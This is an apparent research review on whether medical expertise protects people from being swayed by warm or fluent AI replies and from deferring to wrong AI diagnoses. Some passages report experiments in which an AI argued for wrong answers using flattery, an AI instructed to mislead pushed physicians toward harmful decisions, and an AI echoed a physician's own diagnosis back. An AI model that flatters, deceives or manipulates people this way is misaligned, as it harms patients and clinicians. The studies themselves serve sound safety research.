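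That contrast is somewhat unfair to the crowdworkers. Between 2 and 11 of them rated each of these conversations, so there were often more chances for one to disagree. The three experts are authors of the paper, and one of them trained with another, which could make them agree more than independent experts would. But lack of instruction does not seem to explain the whole gap, because in one of the four sets of conversations, crowdworkers who had received up to an hour of training still matched the experts' scores less closely than the experts matched each other's.

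Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers follow the rule that "it's the thought that counts" and give credit for good intentions. If so, lay people may respond to sincerity cues more than experts do. The researchers say this is speculation, and the crowdworkers may simply have put in less effort.

It is also unclear whether the experts were right. For nine components, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received. The crowd's scores matched these ratings more closely than the experts' did on six of the nine (median kappa 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts). Kumar and colleagues warn that both the crowd and the recipients may have inflated their scores out of politeness, which would make them agree without either judging well. Still, receiving a message gives someone partial authority on whether it made them feel understood, but none on whether medical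 advice is correct.

### Medical answers rated by both groups

Physicians and patients can be expected to differ more when the replies contain facts to check. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same 90 AI answers to questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical advice. The answers came from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, and the raters did not know which model had written each one. The physicians distinguished clearly between the models, scoring ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency, and lowest for potential harm. Lay people rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them.

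The two groups answered different questions, so the ratings don't show that lay people couldn't see the difference in quality. Lay people rated how easy each answer was to understand, how easy it was to act on and how trustworthy it seemed. Three answers can be equally clear and still differ in accuracy. Of the lay ratings, trustworthiness should follow accuracy most closely, and for Gemini, lay people did place more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate. For ChatGPT, lay people found the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete harder to understand.

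*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) has a similar limitation. It concerns advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, for example by tracking their phones. Participants rated how confident they would be in following each reply and how difficult that would be. Their ratings did not differ significantly between replies that experts judged perfect and those that experts judged imperfect. But experts judged only 22 replies perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference. An imperfect reply can also be easy to follow, so ease is not a good measure of quality.

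The clearest comparison comes from *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, in which physicians and patients used the same scales to score doctors' and ChatGPT's answers about inflammatory bowel disease. Physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate (p = .02), while patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate (p < .001).

Warmth probably doesn't explain the patients' mistake, because they found the doctors' answers more empathetic than ChatGPT's (p = .003). Physicians saw no difference in empathy. Completeness is a more likely explanation, since both groups thought ChatGPT's answers were much more complete, and patients may have taken this as a sign of accuracy. Physicians still preferred the doctors' answers on accuracy. It's unclear from the ratings whether physicians gave completeness less weight than patients did or found errors that outweighed it.

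In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated physicians' and a chatbot's replies to messages from people with cancer. The panel trusted the two about equally when the replies provided general education. When the replies concerned medical decisions, the panel gave the chatbot one of the two lowest trust ratings 49 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for physicians. The panel also found the chatbot's replies about decisions much less complete, so patients without medical training could apparently tell that something was missing.

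### Professionals who favoured the AI's replies

A 2023 study by John Ayers and colleagues compared 195 replies by physicians on r/AskDocs with replies from ChatGPT, according to Quartz. Licensed health care professionals rated 45.1 per cent of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the physicians' replies, and preferred ChatGPT's reply 78.6 per cent of the time. Many people have since read the study as proof that AI is better at empathy than doctors.

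The professionals preferred ChatGPT's replies, which suggests that clinical training doesn't make people indifferent to warmth. But ChatGPT's replies were also about four times as long, with a median of 211 words against the physicians' 52. The extra length left room for explanation and practical advice as well as sympathy, so the professionals may have preferred these replies because they contained more useful information.

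A later study, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, repeated the comparison with a large sample of people recruited online. These participants also found the chatbot's replies more empathetic and better overall, and they liked and trusted those replies more. Coders who examined the wording found that the chatbot's replies contained more validation, more praise for seeking help and more medical information. Participants gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician.

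Any rater, expert or not, should give a reply a higher empathy score if it contains more sympathetic language. Warmth has swayed a rater's judgment only if it also makes her think better of the advice. The 2023 study can't show whether this happened, because the replies differed in length and substance as well as tone.

There is some direct evidence that length matters. In one experiment, medical students rated ChatGPT's full-length answers about breast reconstruction as more empathetic than answers from surgeons and other clinicians, but its brief answers did not score significantly differently from the clinicians' (p = .125). Similarly, in the 1985 persuasion experiment, longer arguments appeared to raise even knowledgeable students' opinion of the speaker.

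*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this experiment and 14 other comparisons of empathy. Thirteen of the 15 favoured AI, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. Across the 13 studies with suitable data, ChatGPT's average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. With that advantage, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would seem more empathetic than a randomly chosen human one 73 per cent of the time.

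Howcroft and colleagues criticize how these studies measured empathy. Fourteen of the 15 used unvalidated measures, and many relied on a single question, such as how empathetic the reply was from 1 to 5. The other study used a validated questionnaire, the ten-item Consultation and Relational Empathy measure, which is scored from 10 to 50. In that study, ChatGPT scored only 1.38 points (0.15 standard deviations) higher than neurologists, the smallest advantage for AI among the 13 combined studies. The neurology replies may have been unusual in other ways, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the much larger average advantage.

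The raters were also observers, not the patients who had asked the questions, and results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. Another review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), found an even higher average of 1.02 standard deviations across four studies. This is weak confirmation because the two reviews share some research, including the 2023 study and the neurology comparison. The 2026 review found no randomized trials of how LLMs affect communication.

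The most relevant studies to whether expertise protects evaluators are those in which both professionals and patients rated empathy. In one of them, *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, patients scored ChatGPT above a panel of medical experts for both empathy and usefulness. Howcroft and colleagues report that specialists also rated ChatGPT more empathetic. The table adds other comparisons from their review, and its last row comes from the study of bowel disease.

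| Subject of the replies | Professionals' empathy ratings | Patients' or lay people's empathy ratings |
|---|---|---|
| General medical questions | Favoured ChatGPT | Favoured ChatGPT |
| Thyroid conditions | Favoured ChatGPT (p = .007) | Favoured ChatGPT (p < .001) |
| Lupus, in Chinese | Favoured ChatGPT by 0.48 points out of 10 (p < .001) | No clear difference (0.18 points, p = .25) |
| Lupus, in English | No clear difference (0.13 points, p = .80) | Favoured ChatGPT by 1.32 points out of 10 (p < .001) |
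| Dermatology | Favoured physicians (p = .001) | Leaned towards physicians (p = .09) |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | No clear difference (p = .70) | Favoured doctors (p = .003) |

If expertise reliably made people less responsive to an AI's warmth, professionals would give AI a smaller advantage than patients do. They did for the lupus answers in English, but gave AI a larger advantage in Chinese. For thyroid conditions, the statistical evidence of an advantage was stronger among patients, though p-values also depend on the number of raters and replies. For bowel disease, professionals rated ChatGPT slightly higher than patients did. These figures show no consistent sign that professionals discount warmth, and they measure how warm the replies seemed rather than whether warmth changed anyone's opinion of the advice.

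Psychotherapists are an interesting test because a supportive manner is part of their own work. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers to questions from Counsel Chat, a forum where therapists reply to the public. Each participant read three questions, each with one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The researchers did not mention AI until the ratings were complete.

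Both groups generally rated the AI answers higher for clarity, encouragement and respect. The therapists also found them more acceptable professionally. Yet only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend an LLM to patients even for general information, and 70 per cent said they were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in therapy.

The high ratings don't show that the AI's tone misled the therapists. The researchers had checked all the answers for harmful content, so the therapists may have had few serious errors to catch. The AI answers were longer and more positive than the human ones, and the therapists who wrote on the forum may have taken less care than they would with their own patients. Confident framing probably doesn't explain the preference, because the AI answers contained more hedges, such as "possibly" and "it depends".

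The study is also too small to show whether therapists favoured the AI less strongly than the public did. The therapists rated 69 pairs of answers in total, and the public rated 450. The therapists' results were less statistically significant, but that would be expected from a smaller group even if both groups had the same preference.

### Whether warmer replies are safer

*Asymmetry between warmth and clinical substance in multilingual consumer health AI* tested whether warm replies were also the safest, in which case preferring them would do little harm. The researchers put 21 patient questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in six languages, producing 504 replies. Two physicians for each language scored every reply for empathy, safety, accuracy, referral and cultural fit, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

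The share of ratings that marked a reply as catastrophically unsafe ranged from 3.6 per cent in English to 15.5 per cent in Hebrew and Thai, but the replies were about equally warm in every language. Most of the failures were omissions. For example, none of the 24 replies to a question about stroke conveyed that treatment is urgent, and nothing in them would make a patient who doesn't already know this suspicious.

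Empathy scores did not help identify the dangerous replies, so a caring tone was no evidence that these chatbots' advice was safe. The scores had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.49. AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen pair of replies, one dangerous and one not, in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The same physicians scored both empathy and safety. If warmth had made them rate replies as safer, they should have given their catastrophic ratings mostly to colder replies, and the AUC would have moved away from 0.5. The result therefore suggests that physicians can recognize a reply as kind without concluding that it is safe.

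It is only a hint, though. Warmth varied little between languages, and if it also varied little from reply to reply, it had little chance to influence the safety scores. The warmer replies may also really have been more dangerous, and a bias in their favour may have hidden this in the scores. No lay people rated the replies, so the study can't show that they would have done worse.

Not all lay people welcome warmth, either. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues asked 191 people who care for children to rate GPT-4o's answers about childhood infections, written in brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic styles. After adjusting for seven other qualities, each extra point of satisfaction with an answer's warmth was associated with 48 per cent higher odds of greater overall satisfaction. Usefulness mattered more, with each extra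 point associated with odds about two and a half times as high.

These associations are between ratings from the same person, so someone who liked an answer for another reason may also have rated its warmth highly. The written comments are more informative. Some caregivers appreciated the emotional support, but others found it insincere and thought it made the chatbot less credible. One might hope for that conclusion from an expert, but a study that compares physicians with the average lay rater would not show that some lay people reach it too.

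## Experiments that give wrong AI advice to people of different expertise

Some experiments test whether people follow AI advice, which ratings of replies don't show. Participants get advice that is sometimes wrong, and researchers count how many correct answers they lose because of it. If experts lose fewer than other people do, their training may be protecting them.

The best evidence of this kind concerns skin disease. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the detailed results are in the preprint.

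### How the skin study worked

Every participant judged 12 photographs twice, once with the AI's advice and once without it. Lay people had the easier task of deciding, after a short tutorial, whether each photograph showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two.

Physicians and students had to name the disease and could enter three diagnoses in order of likelihood. Most of their photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or skin lymphoma, and the rest showed other common conditions. The AI diagnosed 79 per cent of these photographs correctly. The wrong advice in both tasks came from the AI's own mistakes, not errors the researchers planted.

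The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four forms of advice. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and a confidence figure. The other groups saw the diagnosis with a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. About half the participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the advice. The others saw the advice first and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

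One AI model made the diagnoses, and the researchers then asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, to explain each one in writing, whether it was right or wrong. They told GPT-4V to write short bullet points, list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may have made the text sound more confident. The text also gave specific reasons, so the study can't separate the effect of confident framing from the effect of content. It did not test persona warmth.

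### What written explanations did to lay people

AI advice raised lay people's overall accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent, but their accuracy fell sharply on the photographs that the AI got wrong.

| Form of advice | Change in lay accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
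| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

On its own, the larger loss with written explanations could be due to chance (p = .11 for the comparison with the bare diagnosis). But the explanations also increased the gain from right advice. The difference between the changes produced by right and wrong advice grew significantly, from 23 points with a bare diagnosis to 35 points with a written explanation (p = .03).

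Most of the harm occurred even without the explanation. Lay people lost 14.6 points when they saw only a diagnosis and a confidence figure, and about 6.5 points more when they also saw the explanation. Ignoring the explanation but still trusting the AI's diagnosis would therefore have avoided less than a third of the loss.

The explanations were also useful on average, because the AI was usually right. Compared with a bare diagnosis, they added 4.8 points when it was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the explanations help overall when

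4.8 × *a* > 6.5 × (1 − *a*)

This is true whenever the AI is right more than about 58 per cent of the time, assuming people would respond the same way to a less accurate system. The AI in this experiment was right 83 per cent of the time. Being open to fluent explanations therefore isn't always a mistake for a lay person, though it makes the AI's errors more harmful.

Lay people were poor at telling good explanations from bad ones, as rated by three dermatologists. When the AI was right, even low-quality text raised lay accuracy by about 9 points more than low-quality sets of similar images did, and by about 11 points more than low-quality heat maps. When the AI was wrong, the text rarely described signs that weren't there, and more often gave too much weight to ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that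 one half did not match the other. A lay person can see the mismatch but may not know that harmless moles can look like that too.

Conversation may be even more persuasive than a written explanation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an LLM that argued for an assigned answer. These conversations persuaded people substantially more than a message that only named an answer. Without feedback on their answers, people gave in 48 per cent of the time to an assistant that was always wrong and 38 per cent of the time to one that was always right. With feedback, they gave in 21 per cent of the time to the assistant that was always wrong and 67 per cent of the time to the one that was always right.

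Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success in those conversations. It is the closest thing to a warm persona in these experiments, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so it may not have caused the success. The study also did not compare professionals with lay people.

### Why the physicians had little to lose

Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy in the skin study. The estimated changes ranged from 0 to 2 percentage points across the four forms of advice, and none was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own training. In Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a non-expert may use the explanation to form an initial opinion.

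However, without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5 per cent of the time, and one of their three choices was correct 16.1 per cent of the time. Wrong advice could therefore have lowered their first-choice accuracy by at most about 11.5 points. Lay people started at about 70 per cent, so their accuracy could have fallen much further.

The sample was also small. Only about 19 physicians for each form of advice gave an answer before seeing any advice. Each saw two or three wrong diagnoses, which makes about 50 judgments per form. At 11.5 per cent accuracy, only five or six of those would have been right initially. Lay people who read wrong explanations lost about three in ten of their correct answers. If physicians had lost the same proportion, they would have lost fewer than two correct answers for each form.

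Accuracy scores also don't capture deference when someone switches from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a physician first diagnoses eczema in a patient who has lymphoma, then switches to Lyme disease because the AI suggests it. She has followed wrong advice, but she scores zero both times. This can't happen in the lay task, which has only two options, so any switch changes the score. A better test of the physicians would count how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

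Some evidence suggests that physicians did not simply follow the AI's suggestions. With its help, their first choices were correct about 33 per cent of the time, although the AI was right about 79 per cent of the photographs, so they must have put its correct diagnoses first less than half the time. They were more willing to include its suggestion somewhere on their list, since the share of lists containing the right answer rose by 43.5 points to about 60 per cent. This looks like general caution about the AI, which would limit both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice.

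The physicians' confidence provides better evidence that expertise protects evaluators. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of .08). With written explanations, the correlation rose significantly, to .49 (p = .018). Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. Such explanations therefore seem to have helped physicians recognize the limits of their judgment but misled lay people about theirs.

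### Whether physicians discounted the text

If expertise makes people discount fluent explanations, adding an explanation to a bare diagnosis should change physicians' answers less than lay people's. The table uses the preprint's regression results for a rough comparison, showing the difference between each group's accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice.

| | Diagnosis only | Written explanation | Effect of adding the explanation |
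|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 23 points | 35 points | +11 points (p = .03) |
| Physicians | 35 points | 22 points | −13 points (p = .12) |

The explanations made lay people's accuracy depend more on whether the AI was right, and may have made physicians' accuracy depend less on it. Neither result proves that the groups differ, but the two effects are about 2.5 standard errors apart, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. This is the closest the study comes to showing that experts discount fluent text.

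But most of the physicians' 13-point difference comes from right advice, from which they gained 10 points less when it came with an explanation. They may have distrusted the explanation, or found faults in its reasons and rejected a correct diagnosis along with them. When the advice was wrong, the explanation improved their accuracy by only 3 points compared with a bare diagnosis (p = .65), so the result has little to do with resisting bad advice.

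The two groups also did different tasks, which weakens this comparison as it does the rest of the study. GPT-4V's explanations for lay people followed a standard checklist for melanoma, while its explanations for physicians covered a much wider range of diseases. The explanations may simply have been less useful on the physicians' harder task.

### Medical students on the physicians' task

Xu and colleagues recruited the 320 medical students to deal with the difference between the tasks. The students judged the same kind of photographs as the physicians and received the same four forms of advice. The researchers classed participants as deferential if they judged at least some photographs correctly when the AI was right, but none correctly when it was wrong. After the researchers adjusted for age, experience and other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage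 points lower among physicians than among students (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less (2.2 to 12.4).

These results make it less likely that the easier task explains why lay people deferred more than physicians. They also suggest that knowledge of the specific topic matters, as well as general medical training. But the difference between physicians and students is modest, and the lower end of its confidence interval is close to zero.

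The measure of deference doesn't distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and gets 11.5 per cent of diagnoses right. If she sees two photographs, she has a 78 per cent chance of getting both wrong (0.885 × 0.885). If she sees three, she has a 69 per cent chance of getting them all wrong. If the AI is also wrong about those photographs, she may count as deferential without having taken any advice. In the lay task, someone who ignores the AI and is right 70 per cent of the time has only a 9 per cent chance of getting both wrong.

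Some of the students' apparent deference may therefore just reflect weaker knowledge of dermatology. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate without AI, because people who know less will tend to fit the definition of deferential more often, whatever they do with the advice. The lead author, quoted by Zewe, may still be right that those who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray.

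Deference did not fall steadily with experience either. In the preprint, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16 points less deferential than those with one to three years, but there was no significant difference for people with five to ten years or with more than 20. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, nevertheless describes resilience as increasing directly with clinical experience.

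Some of the protection may come from habits of thought that aren't specific to medicine. Among the physicians and students, the share who deferred was 4.4 percentage points lower for each extra point scored on a short set of reasoning puzzles (p < .001). Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that people who reported enjoying effortful thinking were best at resisting an LLM's arguments. If professionals are more likely to have these habits, a difference between them and lay people could reflect the habits rather than expertise.

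### Advice before or after the person's own judgment

Physicians' resistance may depend on when they see the advice. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. The lead author told Columbia DBMI that physicians deferred particularly strongly when explanations were shown first.

The evidence for this is weak. Each group had about 19 physicians, so a 19-point difference represents fewer than four people. After adjustment, the difference was 12 points and not significant (p = .15), with a confidence interval from 4 points in the opposite direction to 29 points. Lay people also seemed more deferential when the AI came first, by an average of 8.4 points, but none of the individual differences was significant after adjustment.

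Seeing the AI's advice first made no clear difference to final accuracy in either group. One reason is that the AI was usually right, so what people gained by deferring to it on most photographs offset what they lost on a few. Hiding the advice afterwards did little to change people's answers. Physicians who had seen the AI first were only 2.3 points more accurate when they reconsidered without it (p = .47), and lay people's accuracy hardly changed.

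It is still plausible that a physician should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. If her knowledge protects her by giving her something to compare with that answer, she needs to use it before the answer influences what she notices. Xu and colleagues recommend this order for clinical tools, and the lack of a difference in final accuracy suggests that it has little downside. But the experiment doesn't establish that it reduces physicians' deference.

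### Radiologists with more to lose

An earlier experiment avoids the problem of low accuracy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience read 50 breast X-rays. Radiologists classify these images using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious an image looks. An AI system supposedly suggested a category for each X-ray.

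The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

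All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but still wrong more than half the time. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Moderate experience helped very little, so the protection may take many years to develop.

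The most experienced radiologists were much better at resisting suggestions that made an image seem too suspicious. They averaged 1.2 on a score of how far people followed such suggestions, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 4.0 for inexperienced ones.

The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the differences combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. If the radiologists would have been right less than 80 per cent of the time on their own, wrong suggestions did less harm than the table implies. The exact figures are also uncertain because the three groups had only 27 people in total. But the overall effect was so large that, even with these problems, experience is unlikely to have given complete protection.

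The suggestions were bare categories with no explanation, so there was no tone to discount. An expert who is indifferent to warm or confident wording may still defer to an AI because she thinks it is accurate. Wording can add to deference, but the lay results in the skin study suggest that people can defer a great deal without it, since most of the loss occurred without any written explanation.

The physicians' low accuracy may have hidden some of their deference, and the comparison with the radiologists supports this. Radiologists who could get about 80 per cent of images right lost many correct answers, while physicians who could get 11.5 per cent right lost almost none. Other differences between the experiments may also have contributed to this gap, such as the answer format. The radiologists chose among a few standard categories, which makes it easy to adopt a suggestion, whereas the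 physicians had to type the name of a disease.

A later study of breast X-rays suggests that experts can lose the benefit of their training when an AI's wrong answer discourages them from looking for tumours they would recognise. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly suggested that there was nothing to find. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked less at the cancers.

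Clinicians also defer to AI in judgments that rely less on images. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, experienced and inexperienced clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 per cent when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not vary with the system's accuracy. Teaching physicians about AI's weaknesses may not solve the problem, since *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians with AI-literacy training.

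### How much experience helps

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6 per cent among students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers, the professionals who take medical images. This experiment and the breast X-ray experiment together provide three comparisons between people of different experience who judged the same images.

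| Comparison | Least experienced group | Most experienced group | Deference remaining in the most experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast X-rays: accuracy lost between right and wrong suggestions | 59.9 points | 36.8 points | 61% |
| Breast X-rays: score for following suggestions that were too high | 4.0 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Radiography: accuracy lost when the AI was wrong | 9.6% | 4.3% | 45% |

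On these measures, the most experienced people deferred about a third to three-fifths as much as the least experienced, so experience seems to reduce deference substantially but not eliminate it. This range is rough because two of the comparisons come from the same 27 radiologists and the measures are not equivalent.

The experiments also compare professionals with people who have some training, not with the public. Lay people may defer more than students do, in which case the full benefit of expertise would be larger than these comparisons show. But the experienced groups may also differ from the less experienced ones in ways unrelated to what they know. The radiographers trusted AI less than the students did, and were probably older. Someone who distrusts AI in general will follow wrong advice less often, even if she can't tell that it is wrong.

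Many experiments find no clear benefit from expertise. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reports four studies in which expert clinicians followed AI advice less often than novices and seven that found no clear relationship. Some of those seven may have had too few participants to detect a difference between groups of clinicians. Even so, experiments with clear differences are not typical of the literature, and a reader who saw only those would probably overestimate how reliably expertise protects evaluators.

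### The cost of ignoring good advice

Following the AI less often helps only when the AI is wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which novices tended to follow poor advice too readily, while experts tended to reject advice that was better than their own judgment. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

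*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after a correct suggestion (p = .042). Experts were more likely to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it (p = .042). Deference can't explain the experts' result, since they moved away from the AI's answer. Some may have been reacting against the AI, or may have been unsure.

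Experts need to tell which AI advice to reject in order to benefit from it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* presents physicians with a fictitious disease to examine whether they can do this without relevant knowledge.

An experiment on diagnosing middle-ear infections suggests that clinical experience can help people judge when to follow AI advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* gave physicians and medical students advice that was right 86 per cent of the time. Medical students were the most likely to follow wrong advice and to keep their own wrong diagnosis when the advice was right, and the least experienced physicians came next. The most experienced physicians were the most accurate with the advice. Its estimated overall influence was as large on them as on the least experienced physicians, so they seem to have done better by choosing when to follow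 it.

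## Trials in which professionals check flawed AI output

Hospitals and companies that let AI draft their work usually rely on a professional to check it. To test how well this works, researchers have planted errors in AI output or recorded what an AI wrote when a professional questioned it. These trials included no lay people, so they show how far AI can mislead experts in their own field but not whether experts do better than lay people.

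### Physicians trained to use AI

Training in how AI goes wrong might help professionals catch more of its errors. In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They were free to consult suggestions from ChatGPT as well as their usual reference sources. Half of them had access to accurate suggestions for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

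*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the signals between nerves and muscles. The altered suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram (a test of electrical activity in the muscles) that the physicians had never received.

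A physician could catch this error by recognizing that the antibodies point to a different disease, which takes medical training, or just by rereading the case and noticing that it included no electromyogram. The invented test may even have been more convincing to physicians than it would be to lay people, because physicians know that doctors use it to diagnose ALS.

Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, which assumes that physicians who saw some flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases where the advice they saw was accurate.

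| | Accurate advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Estimate for the three cases with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 62% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 62% |

The difference in physicians' reasoning scores was 11.6 points, or 14.0 after adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The published averages understate the effect of the errors because they combine flawed cases with sound ones. If the whole unadjusted difference came from the three flawed cases, physicians lost about 23 points on those.

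Only about 70 per cent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the other 30 per cent lost nothing, the 23-point loss across the group on the flawed cases means that those who did consult it lost about 33 points (23 / 0.7).

Even so, the estimate implies that about six in ten first-choice diagnoses were correct when the available advice was wrong. Scores also varied more in the group with flawed advice (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), as one would expect if some physicians rejected the errors and others adopted them.

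This trial can't show whether AI training helped, because both groups had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 23 points on the flawed cases, or 40. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign the training as well as the errors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with 60 physicians, has the same limitation because all of them had AI training.

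The trial also had no group that worked without AI. The comparison group saw accurate suggestions, so part of the difference may reflect the help those suggestions gave rather than harm from the errors. A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac also describes, measured harm more directly. In it, 457 clinicians in 13 US states assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked unaided. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to reduce the loss.

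An AI instructed to mislead can do more damage. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) found that 225 physicians made harmful decisions at 49 per cent of the targeted decision points with such an AI, compared with 2 per cent with one instructed to help. Clinical experience gave no clear protection.

Tone may not explain the results of the trial in Pakistan. Qazi and colleagues varied whether the advice was right, not how fluent it was, although NEJM Clinician presents the trial as a test of whether physicians fall into a "fluency trap". No participant saw the same errors in hesitant or clumsy wording. AI also misled professionals without a chatbot's prose in the breast X-ray experiment and in Jabbour's study.

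### Asking for a second opinion

Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, which might help a physician resist wrong advice, made no clear difference to accuracy in the skin study. Two newer experiments that Bihorac describes had similar results. In one, 70 US-licensed physicians worked through written cases. Their reasoning scores averaged 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when the physician did, and the difference was not significant. In the other, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Noting their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

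Telling the AI that judgment may also make its answer less useful. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the first experiment, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it had been given them, compared with 3 per cent when it answered first.

A physician who shares her diagnosis and then asks for a second opinion may therefore get her own opinion back. If the AI would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, she learns nothing from its agreement. This can mislead her even when the wording isn't warm, and discounting warm wording wouldn't protect her. She could avoid the problem by writing down her diagnosis and not showing it to the AI.

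### Whether physicians discount advice because it comes from AI

General suspicion of AI might partly protect physicians even when they can't see what is wrong with a particular suggestion. Physicians do express such suspicion (in the diabetes study, they uniformly rejected AI as a clinical authority), but they don't necessarily act on it.

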